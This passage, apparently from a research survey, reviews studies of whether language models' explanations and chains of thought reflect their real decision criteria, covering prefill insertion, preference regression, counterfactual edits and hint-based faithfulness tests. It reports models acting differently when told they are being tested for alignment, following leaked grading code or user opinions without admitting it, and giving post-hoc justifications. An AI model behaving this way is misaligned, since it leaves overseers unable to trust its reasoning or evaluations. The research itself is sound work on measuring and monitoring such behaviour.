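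They inserted text as the beginning of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. The text argued either for or against the option the model normally preferred. After the model replied, they asked it whether all its earlier text was its own. It could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first.

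Claude Opus 4.5's balanced detection accuracy was between 55% and 68% when the text went against its preference. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model disowns inserted text and how often it accepts genuine text, so guessing would give 50%. Opus 4.5 never disowned genuine text, so these scores mean that it detected between about 9% and 35% of the insertions. It detected roughly a third of the inserted reasoning and of the inserted openings, but few of the inserted earlier answers.

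Other models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings as not its own, while four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 and DeepSeek V3, flagged almost nothing. Detection also depended on how the question was worded. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of inserted reasoning with the most favourable prompt, and less when the question did not mention tampering.

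The researchers also let Opus 4.5 explain how it could tell that text had been inserted. For inserted openings, it cited a style unlike its own in 77% of its explanations and content in 57%, such as a claimed liking for chewy gummies, which it said it could not taste. For inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure in 97%, mainly a visible thinking tag that it rarely writes in casual replies, so much of the detection of inserted reasoning came from a side effect of the experiment. These explanations are self-reports too, but a further test supports them. When the writer of the inserted text could imitate five of Opus 4.5's genuine answers, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two kinds of inserted text.

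Models rarely disown text unless someone asks. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues altered earlier turns in ordinary conversations and told 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 remarked on the change. In one case, the inserted turns showed the assistant boasting about identity theft and phone cloning, and Opus 4.5 replied that it would not say such things. When asked directly, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which the assistant seriously misbehaved, but the researchers had no genuine examples of such behaviour, so they could not measure false alarms. A model that disowns text has not necessarily recognised that someone else wrote it, since Opus 4.6 also disowned most of its own successful coding work.

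A more common reaction is to return to the usual answer. After an inserted opening that praised colour-coded folders, Opus 4.5 finished the sentence and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". The researchers call this resistance. It happened in about half the cases where inserted reasoning opposed the model's preference, but in only about a fifth of the cases where an inserted answer opening opposed it.

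In about four out of five cases, Opus 4.5 went along with an opening that argued for an option it had rejected in all seven wordings. In more than a quarter of all cases, it went along with the opening and then disowned it when asked. A fluent reason is therefore poor evidence that the model holds the view it is defending, so the inserted decision has to be the one the model made.

"Yes, because" should be harder for a model to notice than these insertions, because it has almost no style and states the model's own decision. When the inserted text agreed with the model's preference, models resisted it much less often and usually detected it somewhat less often. But all the insertions in the study were at least 15 words long, so the claim about "Yes, because" is an extrapolation. Evaluators can catch the most obvious failure by discarding any continuation that ends up supporting the opposite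 answer. But a smooth continuation doesn't show that the model took the opening for its own, because detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions.

### Which models still accept a prefill

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can prefill its answers, because they assemble the transcript themselves. Zhong and colleagues did this with Gemma 2, an open model from Google. When people use a model through a company's servers, the company decides whether they can prefill it.

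Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider, covering 14 labs, through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. They sent unfinished answers such as "I prefer coffee because I". A combination passed if the model continued the sentence in all three trials instead of starting a new reply, and only 23 did. The researchers then studied eight models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and the open models Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. None came from OpenAI, but the researchers also excluded models with too few stable preferences, so this doesn't settle whether OpenAI allows prefilling.

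Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to the software company Agno's changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, even through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that a prefill returns an error on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefills can also fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. They also list November 30 as the scheduled retirement date for Sonnet 4.5.

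Some workarounds are also gone. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that developers can no longer turn off the model's thinking or force it to call a tool, which was another way to impose a fixed answer format. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes limits on editing the earlier messages around Claude's reasoning. These limits are meant to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains another model on Claude's output, and they apply to every account using Fable 5.2.

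Anthropic advises developers to replace prefills with instructions in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives the model. An evaluator could tell Claude what it decided and ask it to complete "yes, because" in ten words. But Claude could then think first, hedge, or dispute the decision, so results from real prefills may not apply to this method.

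## The case for inferring criteria from choices

A prefilled "because" makes a model justify a decision it has already made. Some researchers suspect that most explanations are justifications of this kind, whatever the format, and they prefer to infer a model's criteria from its choices.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model's reason came after the choice it explained. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed at that point, because every run had the same transcript and so left the model in the same state. The researchers then let random sampling select an option and added it to the transcript. The model later preferred that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations also supported the option, although chance had helped to select it. When the researchers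 wrote both a choice and a reason into the transcript beforehand, the model reported the reason correctly.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested three models on choices about affordable housing and found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices. Such a rationale may fit the new choice well but be little help in explaining the choice the model would have made without the request.

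Another argument depends on how a criterion is defined. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) draw on superficialism, the philosophical view that what a system believes depends on stable patterns in its behaviour rather than on how it is built. If a criterion is whatever changes the decision, then a model's choices are more direct evidence of its criteria than its explanations, which are only reports.

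### From choices to weights

Psychologists have long used a method called policy capturing, which compares the weights people report with weights estimated from their judgements. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), this research finds that people have real but partial insight into how they weigh criteria.

To apply the method to a language model, researchers pick attributes, generate pairs of options that differ on them, and record which option the model chooses in each pair. They then fit a logistic regression to the choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did to estimate learned weights.

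In Freedman and Toni's version, each attribute is low, medium or high, coded as −1, 0 or 1. For each attribute, the difference *d* is option A's level minus option B's, so it ranges from −2 to 2. As before, the logarithm of P(A) / P(B) equals a constant, *b*₀, plus the sum of each attribute's weight times its difference. The constant captures any general leaning towards the option labelled A. Each product is that attribute's contribution to the choice, and it is positive if the attribute favours A and negative if it favours B.

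Suppose a model is choosing between two drugs, and the fitted weights are as follows.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | medium | high | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Durability | high | low | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Adherence | medium | medium | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.0. If *b*₀ is zero, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.0), or 0.73. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so Freedman and Toni would call it the driver. If the drugs were equally effective, the sum would fall to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the model would choose B slightly more often than A. If they were instead equally durable, the probability would fall only to 0.60.

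An attribute's weight measures how much it matters to the model in general, while its contribution measures how much it counted for or against an option in a particular choice. Safety has a much larger weight than durability, but safety counted against drug A and durability counted for it, so durability explains this choice better than safety does. A model could therefore truthfully name different attributes when asked what generally matters most and when asked what decided a particular case.

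The overall size of the weights also reflects how consistent the model is. If it made the same trade-offs but answered more erratically, all its weights would shrink by the same factor. Comparisons between models should therefore use the ratios between weights.

### Predicting the choice and naming the reason

Freedman and Toni used this method to check whether models can name the attribute that decides their choices. They wrote problems about drugs, public policy and software. The two options in each problem had the same four attributes, and each option was better than the other on at least one, so every choice involved a trade-off. They chose goals that were open to interpretation, such as the best five-year outcome for patients, so that no answer was obviously correct.

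The study used 400 problems to fit the weights and 100 to test them. Each problem had four versions, which differed in the order of the attributes and in which option was called A, and the models answered each version three times. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking before answering. They had to reply with one line giving their choice and the most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

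On the test problems, the behavioural model predicted 80.4% of choices. Weighting all four attributes equally predicted 69.2%, and picking the option that was better on more attributes predicted 63.4%. A perfect score was impossible because the language models were inconsistent. Two answers to the same problem, across its versions and repetitions, agreed only 73.3% of the time.

The attribute that the model named matched the driver in only 61.0% of cases. Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a fresh context, to score from 0 to 1 how decisive each attribute was. The top-scoring attribute matched the driver in 61.3% of cases, which was almost no improvement.

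The models weren't naming attributes at random. In two control versions of the drug problems, the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and it was the driver in at most 1.6%.

The averages also cover a wide range of results. GPT-5-mini with thinking named the driver in 85.2% of policy cases, while GPT-5-nano without thinking did so in only 36.8% of software cases. Thinking improved the match for both GPT-5 models and Qwen3 on every theme. Ministral's match was worse with thinking, but its two settings were separately trained versions of the model, so thinking may not be the cause.

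### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap between 80.4% and 61.0% comes from near-ties. If durability had a weight of 0.55 in the example, it would contribute 1.1 to the choice of drug A, against 1.2 for efficacy. A model that named durability would count as wrong, although the two mattered almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option. The language model and the behavioural model disagreed about the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest.

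The researchers' definition of the driver also lowers the score. In the headline figure, the driver is the attribute that most favours the option the behavioural model *predicted*. In the 19.6% of cases where that prediction was wrong, the driver favours the option the language model rejected, so a sensible explanation of the actual choice cannot match it. Excluding these cases raises agreement to about 76%. The near-tie figures avoid this problem because they use the option the language model chose.

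However, a report can match the driver by chance, because the chosen option often beats the other on only one or two of the four attributes. By a rough calculation that assumes all levels were equally common, randomly naming one of the attributes on which the chosen option was better would match the driver about two-thirds of the time. On average, the models' reports were only modestly better than such guesses, though GPT-5-mini did far better on policy.

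When a language model names a different attribute from the one the behavioural model identifies as driving its choice, changing each attribute can show which matters more. Freedman and Toni found 314 such disagreements in three combinations of model and theme. Removing the behavioural model's attribute from both options changed the language model's choice in 59.2% of them, while removing the attribute the language model had named changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to medium for both options instead changed the choice in 59.6% and 30.6% of them, respectively.

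This is good evidence for the behavioural model because it doesn't depend on how well the regression fits. However, the models were inconsistent enough that some choices would have changed anyway. A choice can also depend on two attributes, so that removing either one would flip it. So the named attribute probably mattered in some of these cases, even though it was less often the most important.

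### Thresholds that models cannot report

Naming the most important attribute doesn't require knowing any thresholds. The 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues did test knowledge of thresholds, by having models edit a case to flip their own prediction. It covered house prices and heart disease as well as the income task described earlier.

When any edit was allowed, models changed far more than necessary. Across the three tasks, they found the smallest edit that would flip their prediction in only 2.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 always flipped its prediction, but on house prices it overshot by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. When it had to propose a house that it would value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest one available (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) in 46% of cases.

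When asked for the smallest edit that would change their prediction, models mostly changed too little. Llama 3.3 70B's edits flipped its house-price prediction only 15% of the time. Across all models and tasks, 14.9% of edits were the smallest that would work, and no model did better than 32% on any task.

The researchers tested whether the models lacked a stable threshold to report by rewording the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the threshold, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Difficulty comparing the sizes of edits did not explain every failure either, since o3 compared them perfectly in 1,000 trials.

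The models may not have tried to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found that the model weighed possible edits but never addressed how it would answer the edited case. It often wrote as if some other system made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers note that training seldom rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

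These results suggest that models can identify which way a field pushes their decision but not where the decision changes. A model can use the fact that larger houses cost more to produce an edit that works, by proposing the largest house possible. Finding the smallest edit requires the threshold. Suppose a model's prediction of heart disease changes when blood pressure falls below 120, and a doctor asks what reading would have changed the prediction for a patient at 135. An answer of 130 would be wrong, and an answer of 90 would be right but would tell the doctor very little about the model's criterion.

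A series of choices can reveal the threshold that the model fails to report. If the model has a single cutoff between 0 and 100 and answers consistently, an evaluator can find it to the nearest whole number in about seven questions by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A logistic regression like the one above would not find the cutoff, because it assumes that every step up in an attribute has the same effect.

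The two approaches can also work together. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) had models propose many edits, then tested each one on the model to see whether it changed the prediction, so the model's suggestions did not all have to be right. This reliably produced edits that flipped the prediction, and was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard method for scoring how much each part of an input matters.

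Newer evidence suggests that larger models are better at finding edits that flip a prediction, at least in ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points. Prompting the models to state the key evidence first made the edits smaller and closer to what people would have changed, but the edits flipped the prediction less often. The study did not measure how close the edits came to the smallest possible, so it doesn't show that larger models can identify their thresholds.

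### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices. Several studies from 2026 compare the two in language models.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The right choice depends on how likely the illness is and how bad each mistake would be. Without the option to defer, someone who thinks missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 10%, the point at which the two mistakes have equal expected harm. The relative harm of the two mistakes therefore determines the probability threshold for a diagnosis.

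The researchers asked each model for the probability of illness in a separate context, then estimated the costs that best explained its decisions. They also asked the models to report the costs they used, both for the task in general and for specific cases. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case | Costs fitted to decisions |
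|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

All four models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave a missed illness than a false alarm. The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but that is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Llama 4 Scout's reports for specific cases did almost as well as the fitted costs, but both did poorly, so its main problem may be that it doesn't apply any costs consistently, rather than that it misreports them.

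The size of such gaps also depends on how researchers ask. In another paper called *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, when asked which of two values mattered more (the stated ranking) and when choosing in 3,000 moral dilemmas (the revealed ranking). When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because weak preferences no longer counted. When they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, since few firm choices remained. A forced choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it is close to indifferent.

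Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that many supposedly revealed preferences come from hypothetical choices with no consequences. In their experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. All 20 strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Choices can reveal a criterion like this without researchers having to suspect it and ask about it, even if the model wouldn't think, or wouldn't be inclined, to mention it.

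### One sentence that changes the weights

If choices reveal a model's criteria, the same model should give each criterion roughly the same weight in similar situations. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that a single sentence could change those weights.

Twenty models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, played a national leader deciding whether to start a war. Each scenario listed the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high. The models rated their willingness to go to war from 0 to 100. The study used all 32 combinations of these attributes, a design called a full factorial experiment. This made the attributes uncorrelated, so an attribute's effect is the average rating when it is high minus the average rating when it is low.

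Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, for a total of 12,800 ratings. The added sentence lowered the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and every model became less willing to go to war.

The sentence also changed which attribute mattered most. Without it, the probability of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models and civilian victims for the other three. With it, civilian victims mattered most for 12 models, as nine switched from success and none switched the other way.

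When the models thought they were being tested, civilian victims became the most influential factor, mainly because the reasons for going to war lost influence. All the scores were lower and closer together in the test condition, so Chupilkin measured effects in standard deviations of each model's scores. The effect of a high chance of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79, and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30. The effect of civilian victims rose from 0.81 to 0.88, a change small enough to be due to chance, so the weights give little evidence that the models cared more about civilians.

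Chupilkin notes that the experiment doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. It tested only one very direct sentence, so less obvious signs of a test might have smaller effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average score fell to 0.06 in the test condition, which left almost no variation from which to infer its weights. But an evaluator who had run only the test condition would have been wrong about what most of the nine switching models do without the sentence. Inferring criteria from choices avoids the problem of dishonest explanations, but the choices may depend on whether the model has been told it is being tested.

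### What fitted weights can miss

The regression above only adds up attributes, so it can miss a rule that depends on how they combine. Suppose a model answers yes only when exactly one of two safeguards is missing. Each safeguard makes yes more likely half the time and less likely the other half, so both fitted weights would be close to zero, even though the two safeguards completely determine the answer. Planted decision trees can contain rules like this.

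Researchers can add terms for combinations of attributes, but ten attributes already have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, a simple model without these terms predicted 80.4% of choices, almost as many as the 80.6% predicted by a more flexible model that estimated a separate probability for each combination of differences. The two models still disagreed about which attribute drove the choice in about 7% of cases, so even a good behavioural model doesn't always identify the decisive attribute.

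The method also needs many more queries than asking the model. Freedman and Toni used 4,800 responses to fit four weights and a constant for each theme and model setting. The war study needed 320 ratings for each model in each condition. A full factorial design with ten attributes instead of five would have 1,024 scenarios instead of 32. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 models decide which of two chatbot replies is better, and used 182.7 million calls to have each model compare the replies on 87 attributes, in both orders.

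Cao and colleagues got stable results when they fitted weights to separate halves of a model's choices. Reliability was above 0.91 for every model, while the weights of different models had an average correlation of only 0.61. The weights predicted about 82% of choices, but the researchers say the weights "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

This caution is needed because, as with planted rules, an explanation can match choices without describing how they were made. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes this argument about using language models to explain human decisions, but it applies equally to explaining the models' own decisions. For example, someone who avoids a gamble may dislike risk in general, dislike losses in particular, or have noticed only the worst outcome. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where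 the explanations predict different choices.

The result also depends on which attributes the researchers include. If they omit one that partly determines the model's decisions, the regression may assign its influence to a listed attribute that often occurs with it. The regression can also shift weight between two listed attributes that usually occur together, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) notes. Generating the cases from scratch, as Freedman and Toni and Chupilkin did, avoids the second problem but not the first.

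With ordinary text, someone also has to decide which attributes each case has. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had the 20 models they studied label questions by features such as how uncomfortable an honest answer would be. The models agreed only moderately (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the inferred preferences changed with the labels. A mismatch between fitted and reported weights may therefore mean that the researcher and the model describe the case differently. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* makes the same point about people.

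Finally, weights from one context may not apply in another, and there is evidence of this beyond the war study. When Yamin and colleagues added an explicit probability of illness to the prompt, models deferred less often and their implied costs changed substantially. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested buying for practical use. A researcher who knows about such a cue can add it to the regression as another attribute, but nobody can list every feature of a prompt that might matter.

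Preferences can also fail to carry over from one kind of task to another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted preferences to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes and predicted 94.4% of new choices of the same type, but, as its title indicates, those preferences did not become incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences measured with standard economic tests did not consistently predict what language models did in resource-sharing games. Models fitted to choices in one game did help predict choices in the others.

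Abels and colleagues got this result by estimating a model's mistakes along with its preferences. A player who thinks only one round ahead may take too much from a shared pool without being selfish, and one who tends to repeat its last move may look more committed to cooperation than it is. An ordinary logistic regression has no separate parameters for such habits, so its estimates of preferences can include their effects.

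## The case for and against reading the chain of thought

Reading the chain of thought takes a single run and needs no list of attributes, whereas fitting weights to choices can take thousands of queries and tests only the attributes that researchers thought to include. The chain of thought also comes before the decision, so it can influence the outcome, unlike a reason written after the answer.

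The case for reading the chain of thought is that language models have to write out long calculations. A model chooses each token in one forward pass, which sends the text through a fixed number of layers once. If a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them in later passes. Suppose a model grants loans only when an applicant's monthly debts are below 40% of income, and the file lists six debts and two salaries. If the model can't add, divide and compare in one pass, it will write out the totals and the ratio, and probably the cutoff too.

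The case against reading the chain of thought is that it may leave out things that influenced the decision, or include things that did not. Anthropic accepts that there is no specific reason why a chain of thought must be accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against treating one as an explanation without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought, and 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

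### The hint test

The best-known check plants a criterion in the question and looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint in those cases.

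If the hint caused the switch, it was a criterion for that decision, and a chain of thought that leaves it out is incomplete.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and Barez and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When the option in that position was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

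Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They used six kinds of hint:

- the user's own opinion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a black square beside the correct option in ten worked examples
- metadata containing the answer
- leaked grading code
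- a message announcing that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. They mentioned the hint more often than the models Chen, Benton and colleagues had tested, at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They mentioned it least often when it was an earlier answer of their own (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%). A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the hint, but a final answer is also much shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning.

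These rates also depend on which classifier is used to measure them. In a separate paper, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. When the hint was a user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Judges can disagree about whether a chain of thought admits to using a hint. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about contract law that came with metadata giving the answer as B. It worked through the law, noted what the metadata said, wrote "I should align with that", and chose B. Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had admitted using the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it had not, on the grounds that the legal argument would have led to B anyway. R1 had chosen a different option without the hint, which supports Claude 3 Opus's judgment,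 although the switch could have been due to chance.

### Why Anthropic dropped the test

That example comes from Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which also describes how Anthropic came to abandon the test. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 4 said that the model used hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings "essentially not at all". The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that Anthropic no longer had a viable test of whether reasoning was faithful.

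Anthropic's explanation was that the test depends on mild misbehaviour, such as sycophantically adopting a user's wrong answer or cheating by copying an answer from leaked grading code. If better-behaved models do neither, they rarely switch answers, which leaves few cases in which to check whether they admit using the hint. More capable models may also need hints less. Redwood Research found that almost every model followed wrong hints more often on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on the easier MMLU exam questions, plausibly because it was less sure of its own answer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* still lists as an open problem how to decide when to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

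Redwood Research tested 30 models and concluded that Anthropic had overstated the change. Newer Claude models followed hints less than older ones, but all still did so. Sonnet 4.5 almost ignored the user's opinion, yet it chose a wrong answer marked by a black square in 24% of eligible cases, and it followed leaked grading code even more often. Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints more than any other Claude model tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. Mayne and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic when they wrote that the test no longer works, although some of its hints have lost most of their effect.

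A fall in how often a model follows hints can obscure changes in how often it admits following them. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* separates how often a model follows a hint from how often it conceals having done so. A model that follows 5% of hints and conceals this in 80% of those cases is influenced without admitting it 4% of the time. One that follows 40% and conceals this in 20% of those cases is influenced without admitting it 8% of the time, although its reasoning looks far more candid in the hint test.

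The test also makes models look worse than they are, because they sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 hardest GPQA questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included correct hints, the test would have attributed those 16 changes to the hints, even though the model would have had no use of a hint to report. Chen, Benton and colleagues corrected for random changes, but they assumed that these were equally likely to land on any option, whereas a model that tries again is more likely to choose the correct one. Hints that point to a wrong answer largely avoid this problem.

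Hidden reasoning also makes replication harder on the newest models. Redwood Research reports that, of the models it tested, Claude Opus 4.7, later Claude models, and all the GPT and Gemini models show only a summary of their reasoning. The full text might mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

### Removing and corrupting the text

The hint test checks whether the chain of thought is complete, while other tests check whether the model uses it at all. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the chains of thought of Claude models, then checked whether the models changed their answers. If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning is removed, it did not need that half. The effect of these edits varied substantially between tasks.

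*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines three properties that such tests could measure. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer.

- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so somebody who read only the reasoning could tell what the answer would be.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. *I* is mutual information, so once somebody has read the reasoning, the prompt tells them nothing more about the answer.
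- **Necessity:** changing *C* changes *A*.

The safety-policy model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. If it writes only "Oversight is low and logging is off," its chain of thought is insufficient, because the answer could still be yes or no. It is also incomplete, because it omits the risk score in the prompt, which would determine the answer.

If the model adds "so the answer is yes", both problems seem to disappear, because a reader now knows the answer and the prompt adds no further information about it. *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) can never exceed *H*(*A* | *C*), which is close to zero when the text gives away the answer. A text that states its conclusion therefore passes both tests even if it never mentions risk. It may also pass the necessity test, since changing "yes" to "no" would probably change the answer. All three properties concern how the text affects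 the answer, but a criterion can also act earlier, by shaping what the model writes.

Necessity is also difficult to measure. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so they expected Qwen3-8B to rely more on its reasoning. But when they blocked each model's access to its reasoning while it was answering, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less. A gradient-based measure ranked the models as expected, but two models are too few to validate a measure.

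### Harder tasks, more influential text

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the chain of thought was necessary by inserting errors into it. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The error might be a 2 changed to a 7 in a maths problem, or a confident claim that the answer to a biology question was the Golgi apparatus. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

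| Questions | Gemma's normal accuracy | Inserted errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu inserted a different kind of error into the maths problems than into the other questions, so these figures are not fully comparable. But when they used the same five kinds of error on the exam questions and the hard reasoning tasks, each kind led to 12 to 24 percentage points more wrong answers on the hard tasks. When they inserted errors in words instead of numbers into the school maths, only 6.5% led to a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A small model trained to reason followed errors less often overall, and its results differed less between tasks.

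This supports the view that models use their reasoning more when the task is hard for them. However, a model may also follow an inserted error because its own answer is uncertain and easily changed. Among the exam subjects, errors had the most effect on "global facts", where they led to wrong answers 53.7% of the time. Recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so Gemma probably followed the inserted text because it couldn't recall the answer.

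Removing text from the chain of thought tests more directly whether the model needs it, but the results are hard to interpret. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted step, because models often have several routes to an answer, and another can take over when researchers block one. The answer may also change only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would have written, as Barez and colleagues point out.

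### Decisions made before the reasoning

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can check whether it has an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this for five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded these values at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for questions the model later answered "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Then they tested how well a new question's position along this direction predicted the model's final answer.

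They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The results for Gemma 2 9B were as follows.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
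| Judging sports claims | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

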